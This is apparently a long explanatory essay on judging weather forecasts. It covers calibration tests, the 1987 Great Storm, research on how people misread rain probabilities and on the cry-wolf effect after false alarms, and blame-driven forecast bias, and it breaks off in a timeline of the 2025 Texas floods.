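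The most useful reply for weather forecasting is to let some true experts fail. Stewart showed that testing generally works if the tester accepts a small chance, judged by their own prior beliefs, of failing a true expert. For example, a skill test could require a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, since Pomatto's impostor usually beats the benchmark by only about 0.1%. If every day really had an independent 33% chance of rain, nobody could have more than a one in 20 chance of beating climatology by that much, because the average likelihood ratio can't be above 1. But an honest expert who correctly says 33% every day would fail too. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this test because it covers only tests that this expert would pass.

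For everyday forecasts, the theorems are a reason not to accept calibration alone as proof of knowledge, but they don't undermine a long record of beating climatology by a wide margin.

### The storm of October 1987

The best-known miss in British forecasting is the storm that struck southern England on the night of 15 October 1987. Beforehand, the television forecaster Michael Fish told viewers not to worry about a hurricane. The Met Office's *Lessons and legacy of the Great Storm of 1987* explains that he was talking about a different storm, in the western Atlantic, which he correctly said would not reach Britain. The storm that hit England was a rapidly deepening low from the Bay of Biscay.

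The storm wasn't technically a hurricane, as defenders of the forecast can also point out. According to the Met Office's *The Great Storm of 1987*, the highest hourly average wind was 75 knots (139 km/h), at a lighthouse off the south coast, and sustained winds reached hurricane force only locally. But people needed to know whether dangerous winds were coming, whatever meteorologists would call them. This is another reason to define the event before judging the forecast.

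A miss can be strong evidence for a forecasting system. The 1987 forecast had no stated probability, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for it. Suppose instead that an ensemble had given a 10% chance of such a storm that night, when the long-run chance was 0.1%. The storm would still have been a miss, because the forecast probability was low, but the likelihood ratio would have been 100 to 1 in favour of the ensemble over climatology.

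Jung, Klinker and Uppala (2003), in *Reanalysis and Reforecast of Three Major European Storms of the 20th Century*, tested how a later system would have done by running ECMWF's 2003 model on the observations from 1987, both as a single high-resolution forecast and as an ensemble of 51. Both indicated a major storm in the area up to four days ahead, though their timing was off by about 12 hours. But forecasts from only 12 to 24 hours ahead still made the storm much too weak, as the original forecasts had.

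Jung and colleagues had clearer success with two older storms, despite having fewer observations. The model predicted, two days ahead, the main features of the 1953 storm that flooded the Netherlands and, three and a half days ahead, those of the 1962 storm that hit Hamburg. This suggests that the 1987 storm was unusually hard to forecast, which partly excuses the original forecasters. It also suggests that ensembles would have helped, since four days' warning of a possible major storm is useful even if the timing is uncertain.

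However, Jung and colleagues chose all three storms because they were disasters, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too, and they acknowledge that three cases are few. To judge how useful a signal like the one for 1987 is, you would also need to know how often the same system predicts a major storm that never arrives. The underestimated winds are more worrying than the original miss, because the fault reappeared in a much better model and at very short range.

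ECMWF's *New climate reanalysis simulates Great Storm of 1987* describes a later and much more detailed reconstruction. The reconstruction can't establish whether the storm was predictable, because it uses observations made during the storm.

### Australia's wet summer

In September 2023, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology gave much of the country a 60 to 80% chance of below-median rain from October to December. An El Niño had led many people to expect a scorching summer. Instead, heavy rain fell on the east coast, and Cyclone Jasper brought floods to northern Queensland. Farmers and others criticized the Bureau, but an article in The Conversation argued that nobody can judge such a forecast from a single season.

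Suppose the outlook for one town gave a 70% chance of below-median rain, and the town had more than the median. The outlook gave this result a 30% chance and climatology gave it 50%, so the result favours climatology by 1.7 to 1. If the outlook had given below-median rain an 80% chance, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1. The miss is evidence against the outlook, but weaker evidence than one dry day after an 80% chance of rain.

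Fifty wet towns in one season provide less than fifty times the evidence of one, because the same weather patterns affected many of them, so the evidence has to come from many seasons. If 70% is the right figure each time, it would typically take about 36 independent outlooks for the results to favour that figure over climatology by 20 to 1. With one outlook a year for the same three months, that would take about 36 years.

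Some of the criticism also concerned months that weren't in the forecast. The outlook ended in December, so rain in January can't show whether it was right. It covered large areas where the weather varied, so a fair check would compare the map with rainfall everywhere, including the places that turned out dry. If people heard only "El Niño" and planned as if drought were certain, the forecast may have been communicated badly, but that doesn't show whether 60 to 80% was a reasonable figure.

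### Misses that should count

Some misses deserve much more weight than these:

- An event to which the forecaster gave no chance at all, once someone has checked the observation.
- More misses than the stated probabilities allow, over enough separate spells of weather, by a standard chosen in advance.
- Misses that go the same way in the same conditions, even if the overall frequency looks right. The weak winds in forecasts of the 1987 storm are a reason to check how the model handles other storms of that type.
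- Misses on occasions when a rival with the same information repeatedly gave the event a higher probability, provided that the rival doesn't pay for this with false alarms on other days.
- Misses that an investigation traces to a broken procedure, such as lost observations, a coding error or a warning that nobody sent. One case can be enough here, because the investigators have found the fault itself and don't need to infer it from the weather. The same fault should count just as heavily on a day when the forecast happens to come true.

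## What people think a chance of rain means

A forecaster can give well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead people who misunderstand them. Misunderstandings also affect how people judge forecasts afterwards. Someone who thinks a "30% chance of rain" means it will rain for 30% of the day will call the forecast wrong whenever the day stays dry.

### Days, time or area?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002. They asked whether the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. They counted the last answer as correct, and it is close to what a calibration check measures.

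| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days (about two-thirds) |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

In the European cities, only a fifth to a third of people chose the answer about days, and people there called it the least appropriate answer more often than any other. One person in Milan said "a percentage of days is most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, most repeated the number. Several in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

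Familiarity with rain probabilities explains little of this. Forecasts in Amsterdam had included them for 27 years, but residents still preferred the answer about time. Across all five cities, people who had spent more of their lives with rain probabilities were more likely to choose the answer about days, but the correlation was only 0.2, so exposure accounts for about 4% of the variation.

Poor explanations may be partly to blame for these misunderstandings. The Dutch weather service's website described a 30 to 70% chance of rain as "possible", but also as "in some places", as if the percentage measured how much of the country would get wet. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists in Italy turned percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

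In three experiments published in 2009, Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues found similar errors among more than 450 students in the rainy Pacific Northwest. In the first, they showed students a chance of rain and asked how much of the time, and over how much of the area, it would rain. The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and only 43% of the students chose it both times. The second experiment used open questions and had a similar result, so the multiple-choice format probably wasn't the main cause of the errors.

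The third experiment tested ways to reduce these mistakes. Some students saw only the chance of rain, some also saw the chance of no rain, and some saw a pie chart below the forecast. Overall, 52% understood that the percentage did not refer to time or area, and students were significantly less likely to make mistakes when the forecast included the chance of no rain. Adding "70% chance of no rain" to "30% chance of rain" gives no new information, but it reminds people that the day may stay completely dry.

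### How the choice of answers changes the result

Surveys disagree widely about how many people understand rain probabilities, partly because they count different answers as correct.

In 1980 Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, what a 30% forecast meant. The researchers counted a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area as correct, essentially the official definition, but 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Only 3% chose the answer about time, and 3% the answer about area, though both were popular in Europe. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest the difference may be because students differ from the general public, or because people favoured the two answers that were longer and more carefully worded.

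YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2023) asked 1,000 American adults what "Precipitation: 80%" means. The correct answer was "There is an 80% probability that it will rain tomorrow in your area", which almost repeats the forecast, so people could choose it without knowing whether it referred to their own street or to anywhere in the area. Of all respondents, 15% thought that 80% of the area would get rain, 7% that it would rain for 80% of the day, and 7% that the area would get 80% of its usual rainfall. Everyone else either chose the correct answer or wasn't sure.

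| Who answered | Answer counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene, Oregon, 1980 | 30% chance at any one point in the area | 39% |
| New York, 2002 | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About 67% |
| Pacific Northwest students, first experiment | Can't tell how much of the time or area | 43% |
| Pacific Northwest students, third experiment | Can't tell how much of the time or area | 52% |
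| US adults, 2023 | 80% probability of rain in your area | 63% |

*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review written for the Met Office, covers studies with an even wider range, from 19% correct in a broad sample of Americans to 79% in an Australian study. Only 55% of weather forecasters in that Australian study chose the correct answer, which suggests that the definition itself is part of the problem.

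The psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota argued in 2019 that the correct answers offered in earlier surveys were clumsily worded. When they offered "X% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" instead, the vast majority of people chose it. But this answer describes a raw ensemble probability, and people can choose it without knowing how often rain follows such a forecast.

In the 2023 YouGov poll, 88% of people aged 65 and over chose the correct answer, but only 41% of those under 30 did. Only 28% of the younger group said they pay attention to precipitation in forecasts, compared with 86% of the older group. The sample included only about 200 people under 30, and some of them may have answered carelessly, but the gap in correct answers is too large to be just sampling error.

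### When a misreading matters

Some misreadings are harmless. If you think a 30% forecast means that 30% of the area will get wet, but you don't know which part, you will still conclude that the chance of rain at your house is 30%.

Other misreadings can be expensive. The market trader with the invented 100-day record should rent her £20 cover whenever the chance of rain at her stall is above 20%. The table shows what she would spend if she followed this rule but misunderstood the forecasts.

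| What she thinks the percentage means | Days she rents the cover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of rain at her stall (correct) | 50 | £1,500 |
| The share of the town that will get rain | 50 | £1,500 |
| The share of the day when it will rain | 100 | £2,000 |
| The chance of rain somewhere in town, with a third of the town getting wet if it rains | 20 | £2,100 |

If she thinks the percentage is a share of the day, she takes even a 10% forecast to mean that some rain will fall, so she rents the cover every day and the forecasts save her nothing. If she thinks it is the chance of rain somewhere in town, which was the most common misreading in Eugene, she divides it by three to get the chance at her stall. She then reads a 40% forecast as only 13%, and leaves her stock uncovered on 12 wet days when she should have protected it.

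There is less evidence about what people do in practice. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% among those who thought the percentage referred to days, 53.5% among those who thought it referred to time and 50.6% among those who thought it referred to region. These differences are small, perhaps because the misreadings matter little for a short errand. Someone who expects rain for half the day would still expect at least a reasonable chance of staying dry for an hour.

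In Joslyn's first experiment, students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. The misreading may have made them more cautious, but other differences between these students and the rest could also explain the result. Carrying an unnecessary umbrella is a minor inconvenience, but the same caution could be much more expensive for someone deciding whether to close a school or salt roads.

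### Decisions with and without uncertainty

Knowing the definition of a rain probability doesn't guarantee that someone can use it, so researchers have also tested people's decisions. Mylne describes a series of experiments that Mark Roulston and colleagues began at Penn State University in 2006. Students played a road manager who had to decide whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, but an untreated road that froze cost more. That loss varied with the day of the week, so the probability above which salting was worthwhile varied too.

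All participants got the same temperature forecasts. One group knew only the average forecast error, a second also knew how uncertain each day's forecast was, and a third was given both that daily uncertainty and the probability of freezing. The daily uncertainty matters because the same forecast can carry different risks. If the forecast is 2°C and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of freezing is about 2% when the typical error is 1°C, but about 25% when it is 3°C. A manager with a cost-loss ratio of 0.125, the published estimate for gritting roads, should treat the roads only in the second case.

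Students who knew the daily uncertainty made more money, and their earnings varied less. Adding the probability of freezing did not improve their results further, even though they needed that number to apply the cost-loss rule. Few students came close to the best possible decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling people about uncertainty helps, but not that a percentage is enough for them to use it well.

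In 2009 Roulston and Todd Kaplan reported an experiment with 153 students at the University of Exeter. For each question, students chose between two events, such as a temperature below 7°C at midday on Monday or below 6°C at midday on Wednesday, and received 50p if the event they chose happened. Those who saw a single temperature for each day picked the more likely event 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw the range of uncertainty. The gap was about the same for men and women, and for students of humanities, business and science. Most of the gap came from questions where a single temperature wasn't enough to identify the more likely event.

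A 2015 follow-up by Marimo and colleagues found a similar benefit. But students given only a single temperature did slightly better on questions they could answer from that number, so extra information may confuse a few people when they don't need it. Students who saw the uncertainty as a graph answered significantly faster than those who saw it in a table, with no clear loss of accuracy.

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc, working with Joslyn, adapted real weather and climate decisions into laboratory tasks. Non-experts consistently made better decisions when the forecasts included uncertainty estimates, although the best way to express the uncertainty depended on the situation.

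Most of these participants were students, but the Met Office and its academic partners reached a wider audience with an online game. More than 8,000 players used various kinds of forecast to decide when and where to sell ice cream. Players whose forecasts gave a chance of rain scored better on average than those whose forecasts didn't. Players who saw only a weather symbol tended to overestimate the chance of rain. Numbers worked better than symbols or a rating of high, medium or low, even when the symbols contained the same information.

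The game is a useful check on the student experiments, but its players chose to take part and may have been unusually interested in weather or puzzles. Both the game and the road-salting experiment also gave people a well-defined problem. In ordinary life nobody tells you how much you would lose by cancelling a picnic or by holding it in the rain, so probabilities could help less.

### The case for giving the public probabilities

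The widest evidence comes from *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review by Ripberger and colleagues (2022) that identified 327 relevant studies. According to Mylne, they concluded that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that doing so generally improves decisions. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with single forecasts found better decisions, more trust or better understanding with probabilities. But a study that found more trust doesn't show that people used the forecast better.

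In 2026 Mylne published a two-part review in the journal *Weather*, which the Met Office says brings together 25 years of research. Mylne says the first part covers ensembles and how to process them into useful forecasts, and argues that public understanding shouldn't be a barrier to using them.

Mylne explains in his 2023 report that ensembles contain information that a single forecast leaves out, and that experiments show many people make better decisions with it. People already treat single forecasts as uncertain, so if they aren't given a probability, they have to guess it themselves. Some people will ignore or misunderstand the extra information, but he thinks it would be perverse to withhold it from everyone else for that reason. He also complains that discussions often start by assuming that people don't understand probabilities and end by calling for more research, although a great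 deal already exists.

This is a strong argument for publishing probabilities. Mylne works for the Met Office, which led or commissioned several of the studies, but the broader review reached the same conclusion. There is much weaker evidence about how much of a forecast's potential value the public would gain. In the road-salting experiment, even students who knew the costs and the probability of freezing made decisions that were well short of the best.

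The Met Office has already added ensemble data to the system behind the seven-day forecasts on its website and app, but told users that they "may not have noticed anything different yet". Ensemble data can improve a forecast without giving people much more information about its uncertainty. The Met Office describes uncertainty more explicitly in its longer online videos, but people have to choose to watch them.

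The Met Office's *How to use our 14-day weather forecasts* introduces a two-week forecast. The choice of format matters more over this range because, in practice, forecasters can predict individual weather systems only about 10 days ahead. A symbol for day 13 could look as trustworthy as one for tomorrow, although the forecast would be far less certain.

### Words, symbols and small numbers

Different people interpret the same words differently, which is a drawback of replacing percentages with words for people who dislike numbers. Their interpretation also depends on the event. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15%. Mylne reports strong evidence that forecasters should put a number next to these phrases, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)".

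Words can also direct attention to one outcome. Juanchich (2024) explains that "there is a chance" makes people think about the event happening, while "it is unlikely" makes them think about it not happening. This effect is separate from any difference in the probability the phrases convey. One study she cites asked people whether they would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of working or one whose success was "quite uncertain". A forecaster's choice of phrase could similarly make the same small risk of flooding sound more or less serious.

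Numbers don't remove these effects completely. People may judge a forecast of "70% chance of sun" more accurate than one of "30% chance of rain". A moderate risk worries them more if it has risen from a low one than if it has fallen from a high one. People who are less comfortable with numbers tend to rely more on context, such as how likely they think similar events are. This is one reason to use both words and numbers.

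Studies of weather forecasts are divided on whether percentages or frequencies, such as "3 in 10", work better, although risk experts often recommend frequencies for medical decisions. Joslyn and Rebecca Nichols suggested that Americans may be used to percentages, or that frequencies work better when there is an actual group of people to count, as there is with patients but not with tomorrow's weather.

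In 2014 the Met Office had the company Navigator test possible forecast designs in four focus groups and 60 interviews. People liked a weather symbol with "chance of" and a percentage, but found maps and unfamiliar graphs confusing. Some thought a figure such as 73% implied too much precision. The Met Office has since suggested other designs, including a symbol split between rain and dry weather, a pie chart and a row of ten small weather symbols. Such rows have helped people understand medical risks, but they are rare in weather forecasts.

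Simple graphics can also hide the probabilities that people need. The colour of a Met Office severe weather warning combines the likelihood of an event with its expected impact, so two warnings of the same colour can describe different risks. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues in 2018, people made better decisions when they saw the likelihood and impact as well as the colour, but the colour still influenced them more than the added information did.

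An hourly forecast for one town leaves less room to misread a percentage as a share of the day or the region, but it can make a serious risk look small. Suppose each of six afternoon hours has a 10% chance of a thunderstorm. The chance of at least one storm that afternoon could be as low as 10%, if any storm would last all six hours, or as high as 60%, if at most one of the hours could have a storm. It would be 47% if the hours were independent. An organiser of an outdoor concert needs the figure for the whole afternoon and can't work it out from the hourly percentages. Mylne therefore sees a use for forecasts that also give the chance of a storm at some time during the afternoon or somewhere within 10 km.

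People may also understand a probability and still not make the choice that is best under the cost-loss model. Paying for protection means accepting a sure loss to avoid a larger possible one, and LeClerc notes that people often prefer to gamble when they face losses. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of people chose to save 200 out of 600 lives for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options by how many people would die, 78% chose the gamble.

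This preference tends to reverse when people read that a loss has a low probability, which should make them more willing to protect themselves. But people face weather risks repeatedly, and rare events seem less likely to those who learn about them from experience. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, an orchard owner who should protect against a 5% chance of frost will see no frost about 19 times out of 20.

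## How people judge forecasters after misses and false alarms

People who repeatedly take precautions that they turn out not to need may begin to doubt the forecaster. Scientific American's *When the Weather Forecast Is Wrong, Don't Shoot the Messenger* describes "The weather report is always wrong!" as a common refrain, which politicians and football coaches sometimes join. But people are much kinder when pollsters ask them about the forecasts they use.

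YouGov polled 1,100 American adults in December 2025. The table shows how people rated the sources they used.

| Source | Very accurate | Somewhat accurate | Not very or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather apps | 33% | 58% | 8% |
| Television | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Weather websites | 35% | 54% | 9% |
| Radio | 26% | 68% | 4% |
| Social media | 18% | 67% | 13% |

In one poll, 91% of weather app users called the apps' forecasts at least somewhat accurate. Among all respondents, 69% called the National Weather Service trustworthy or very trustworthy, and only 3% called it untrustworthy. The accuracy ratings are probably a little high, because dissatisfied people who had stopped using apps weren't asked about them.

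The complaint is consistent with the poll, because most people chose "somewhat accurate", and people who think that can still complain about forecasts. The nine misses in the invented 100-day record are enough for a new story about a useless forecast about every 11 days, and people rarely tell stories about the other 91 days.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on what they called outcome bias. In one, students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The man survived in one version of the story and died in another. Students rated the doctor's decision as worse when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in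 both versions. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said no, but the outcomes still affected their ratings.

The same bias would lead people to call a council foolish for cancelling a fair on an 80% chance of rain if the day then stayed dry. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything the doctor knew, so the man's death gave them no new evidence about the decision. But people judging a weather forecaster don't know how good the information behind the forecast was, so it is reasonable for them to trust the forecaster slightly less after a miss. They are biased if they lose more trust than the evidence justifies.

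Burgeno and Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, measured how much trust people lose, but not how much of that loss is unreasonable. In the first experiment in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, 363 students advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each storm, they saw one forecast two days ahead and a second the day before, decided, and then learned how much snow had fallen. The rule was to close for six inches or more. Students lost two points for closing and six for staying open in heavy snow.

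Burgeno and Joslyn varied whether the second forecast differed from the first and whether it turned out to be wrong by two inches, which was always enough to change the right decision. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after each outcome. Trust averaged 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. It averaged 3.21 for forecasts that stayed the same and 3.07 for those that changed. Relative to how much the ratings varied, being wrong lowered trust about three times as much as changing did.

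That ratio is approximate because the errors were 2 inches, slightly larger than the average change of 1.5 inches. Half of the main forecasts were also wrong in a way that mattered, a far worse record than people see in daily life.

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes a later experiment that used 130 pairs of snow forecasts based on historical records. Inaccuracy still reduced trust, but this time students trusted a forecast more when it had changed. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerted the students to uncertainty and made them more cautious. Because the two experiments had opposite results, it is hard to say whether changing a forecast reduces trust at all.

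People also see forecasts from several providers at once, and these often disagree. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, gave 349 students two snow forecasts side by side. Trust in the main provider averaged 3.51 after an accurate forecast and 2.40 after an inaccurate one, a much larger drop than in the first experiment. Disagreement between the providers did not significantly affect trust overall. When the main provider was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other provider had disagreed, perhaps because the disagreement had made them aware that either forecast could be wrong.

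All three experiments measured what psychologists call calculative trust, or confidence based on past performance. People can also trust a forecaster because they believe the forecaster means well, and this trust may survive a week of poor forecasts. YouGov's question about the National Weather Service probably measured some of both.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Many forecasters worry about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Tornadoes are the usual test case. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, a share known as the false alarm ratio. A high ratio can be sensible when sheltering takes little effort and a tornado can kill, as Roulston and Smith showed with their example of villagers and wolves, but that argument depends on people continuing to respond.

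Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. These effects held up when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. However, casualty records don't show who heard a warning or what they did about it, so the link to people's behaviour is a guess.

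For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, completing 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. Each extra ten percentage points in the ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 18%, enough to take someone from a 50% chance of acting to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%.

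The sample is weaker than it looks because everyone interviewed about the same event had the same county ratio, so the comparison rests on 17 values. The counties also differed in many other ways, including how violent the recent tornado had been. Only 11% of the households Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part.

Nearly two-thirds of their respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, where 1 meant "never", although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. People's estimates of the ratio were not predicted by the official figure and did not predict how they acted. If false alarms discourage people from acting, the effect does not seem to depend on people keeping track of how often they happen.

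Part of the explanation may be that people mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of those interviewed described a justified warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, and some of them thought forecasters were lying. A further 7% meant siren tests and faulty equipment.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states in 2016 for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On average, people put their local false alarm ratio at 39%, but the actual ratio for their counties averaged 87 to 88%. The perceived and actual ratios were again uncorrelated. But this time the actual ratio didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

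The disagreement is too big to be just sampling error. Converted to the same scale as Trainor and colleagues' result, Lim and colleagues' figures imply that ten extra percentage points in the actual ratio raised the odds of acting by 6% in one pair of surveys and 3% in the other. The 95% intervals, calculated from their p-values, run from about 3% lower to 15% higher in the first pair and from 6% lower to 13% higher in the second, so neither includes the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found.

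This is not necessarily a refutation, though, because the counties had issued an average of only about 13 tornado warnings each over five years. Luck alone could move a county's ratio by nine or ten points, and the whole spread between counties was only about 14. Noise that large tends to hide a real effect. The finding about perceived false alarms is odder still. People's estimates of the false alarm ratio had almost no relation to their estimates of how accurate the alerts were, which suggests that many were guessing. People who follow warnings closely may also both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often.

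Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. About 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. People may not act as they say they would in a questionnaire, but these answers don't suggest widespread anger at forecasters.

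In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) reported results closer to the traditional view from a large regional survey. People who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The errors included both false alarms and tornadoes that came without a warning.

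### A controlled test

Only an experiment can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, using a version of the road-salting game that LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. On each of 60 nights, students decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk losing $5,000 if the road froze. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before a computer aid recommended salt. The best threshold was 20%, the ratio of the cost of salting to the possible loss.

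| Aid recommends salt from | Nights it did so | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the decisions of students who got advice with those of students who got none, so a score of 1 means the advice had no influence. Trust rose as false alarms fell, which is the cry wolf effect. But compliance fell sharply at the 40% threshold, where the aid advised against salting on 11 of the 18 nights when the road froze.

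A weather service could warn less often than the costs alone would justify, in the hope that people would take the remaining warnings more seriously. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. Also telling students the chance of freezing worked better, and with the 20% threshold it reduced the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Students with no advice had an expected cost of $1,084, and following the advice perfectly would have reduced it to $920. The advice alone achieved about a fifth of that possible saving, and the advice with a probability achieved more than half.

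The experiment only varied the false alarm ratio between 53% and 68%, so it is not a strong test of what a drastic cut would do. Losing play money on an icy road is also very different from deciding whether to take your children to a shelter at night.

In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues used a slightly more realistic test. They gave 489 students 40 simulated tornado threats, each with seven forecast updates. Students trusted the forecasts most, and made the best decisions, when they saw a percentage chance of a tornado. They trusted colour codes least and often thought the colours showed how severe the tornado would be. Most of the students lived in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare, so they had little real-life experience of tornado false alarms.

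Here are the main studies side by side.

| Study | Evidence | Measure of false alarms | What went with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Actual ratio in the area | 12–29% more deaths per standard deviation |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews after 17 events | Actual county ratio | 18% lower odds of acting per ten points |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Regional survey | Perceived errors of both kinds | Less trust, and weaker intentions to act |
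| Lim and colleagues | About 4,000 online responses | Actual county ratio | No clear change in action |
| Lim and colleagues | The same | Perceived ratio | 8% higher odds of acting per ten points |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Experiment with 354 students | Set by the experimenters | Less trust, mixed effect on compliance |

A cry wolf effect probably exists, but its size in real emergencies is very uncertain. Even the largest estimate doesn't support simply issuing fewer warnings. With the same radar and science, forecasters can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes or warning later. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times have about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other. Better detection would reduce false alarms and allow earlier warnings.

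### How fear of blame changes forecasts

People blame forecasters more for unexpected rain, which can spoil a wedding, than for unexpected sunshine, which is a pleasant surprise. Forecasters who want to avoid complaints therefore have a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain.

In 2008 Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study of The Weather Channel's rain probabilities at 42 US locations over 14 months. The channel's forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40 and 90%, but they overstated low chances of rain. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel said 20%, it rained only about 5% of the time. Local television forecasts could be worse. J. D. Eggleston, a Kansas City father helping his daughter with a school project, tracked local stations' forecasts in 2007. When they gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third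 of the time. He had only a small number of such forecasts from one city, but a 100% forecast should hardly ever fail.

A small change to the Brier score shows how uneven blame could produce this pattern. Suppose viewers mind an error on a wet day w times as much as the same error on a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is q and states p then expects a penalty of

wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

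which is smallest when

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If w is 1, a forecaster does best by reporting the chance they believe. If w is 4.75, a forecaster who believes 5% does best by saying 20%. But the same forecaster should also say 76% when they believe 40%, and The Weather Channel's forecasts in that range were about right. The channel seems to have been reluctant specifically to tell people the chance of rain was low and then have them get wet, since it didn't exaggerate every chance of rain in this way.

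Murphy would have called this a failure of consistency, because the published number no longer matches what the forecaster believes. It also costs users money. If protecting against a loss L costs a tenth of L, someone who trusts the forecast will protect on all 100 days with a stated chance of 20% and spend 10L. If the real chance on those days is 5%, doing nothing would have cost about 5L. Regular viewers could learn to read 20% as 5%, but new viewers couldn't, and the correction would fail as soon as the channel changed how much it inflated the number.

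Blame can also discourage warnings. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, notes that emergency agencies fear both panicking the public and leaving it unprepared. They may be tempted to play down a threat, or to delay a warning in case people are tired of warnings.

It can also make forecasters slow to update their public forecasts. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington warned of historic, destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they didn't immediately tone down the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved offshore, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn describe the delay as an attempt to protect trust by keeping successive forecasts the same. Forecasters also call this consistency, but it is almost the reverse of Murphy's kind, since it means publishing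 an earlier belief instead of the current one. The experiments suggest this was a mistake, because people lose much more trust over a wrong forecast than over a changed one.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose more than 20 feet (6 metres). Floods across the region killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Within a day, officials and politicians were arguing about whether the National Weather Service had failed.

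| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 pm | The weather service issues a flood watch for the area, with 1 to 3 inches of rain expected and 5 to 7 inches possible in isolated spots |
| 4 July, 1:14 am | It issues a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County, which triggers alerts on mobile phones |
| 4:03 am | It declares a flash flood emergency, its most serious level |
| 4:22 am | A firefighter asks dispatchers to send out the county's own phone alert, and they reply that a supervisor must approve it |
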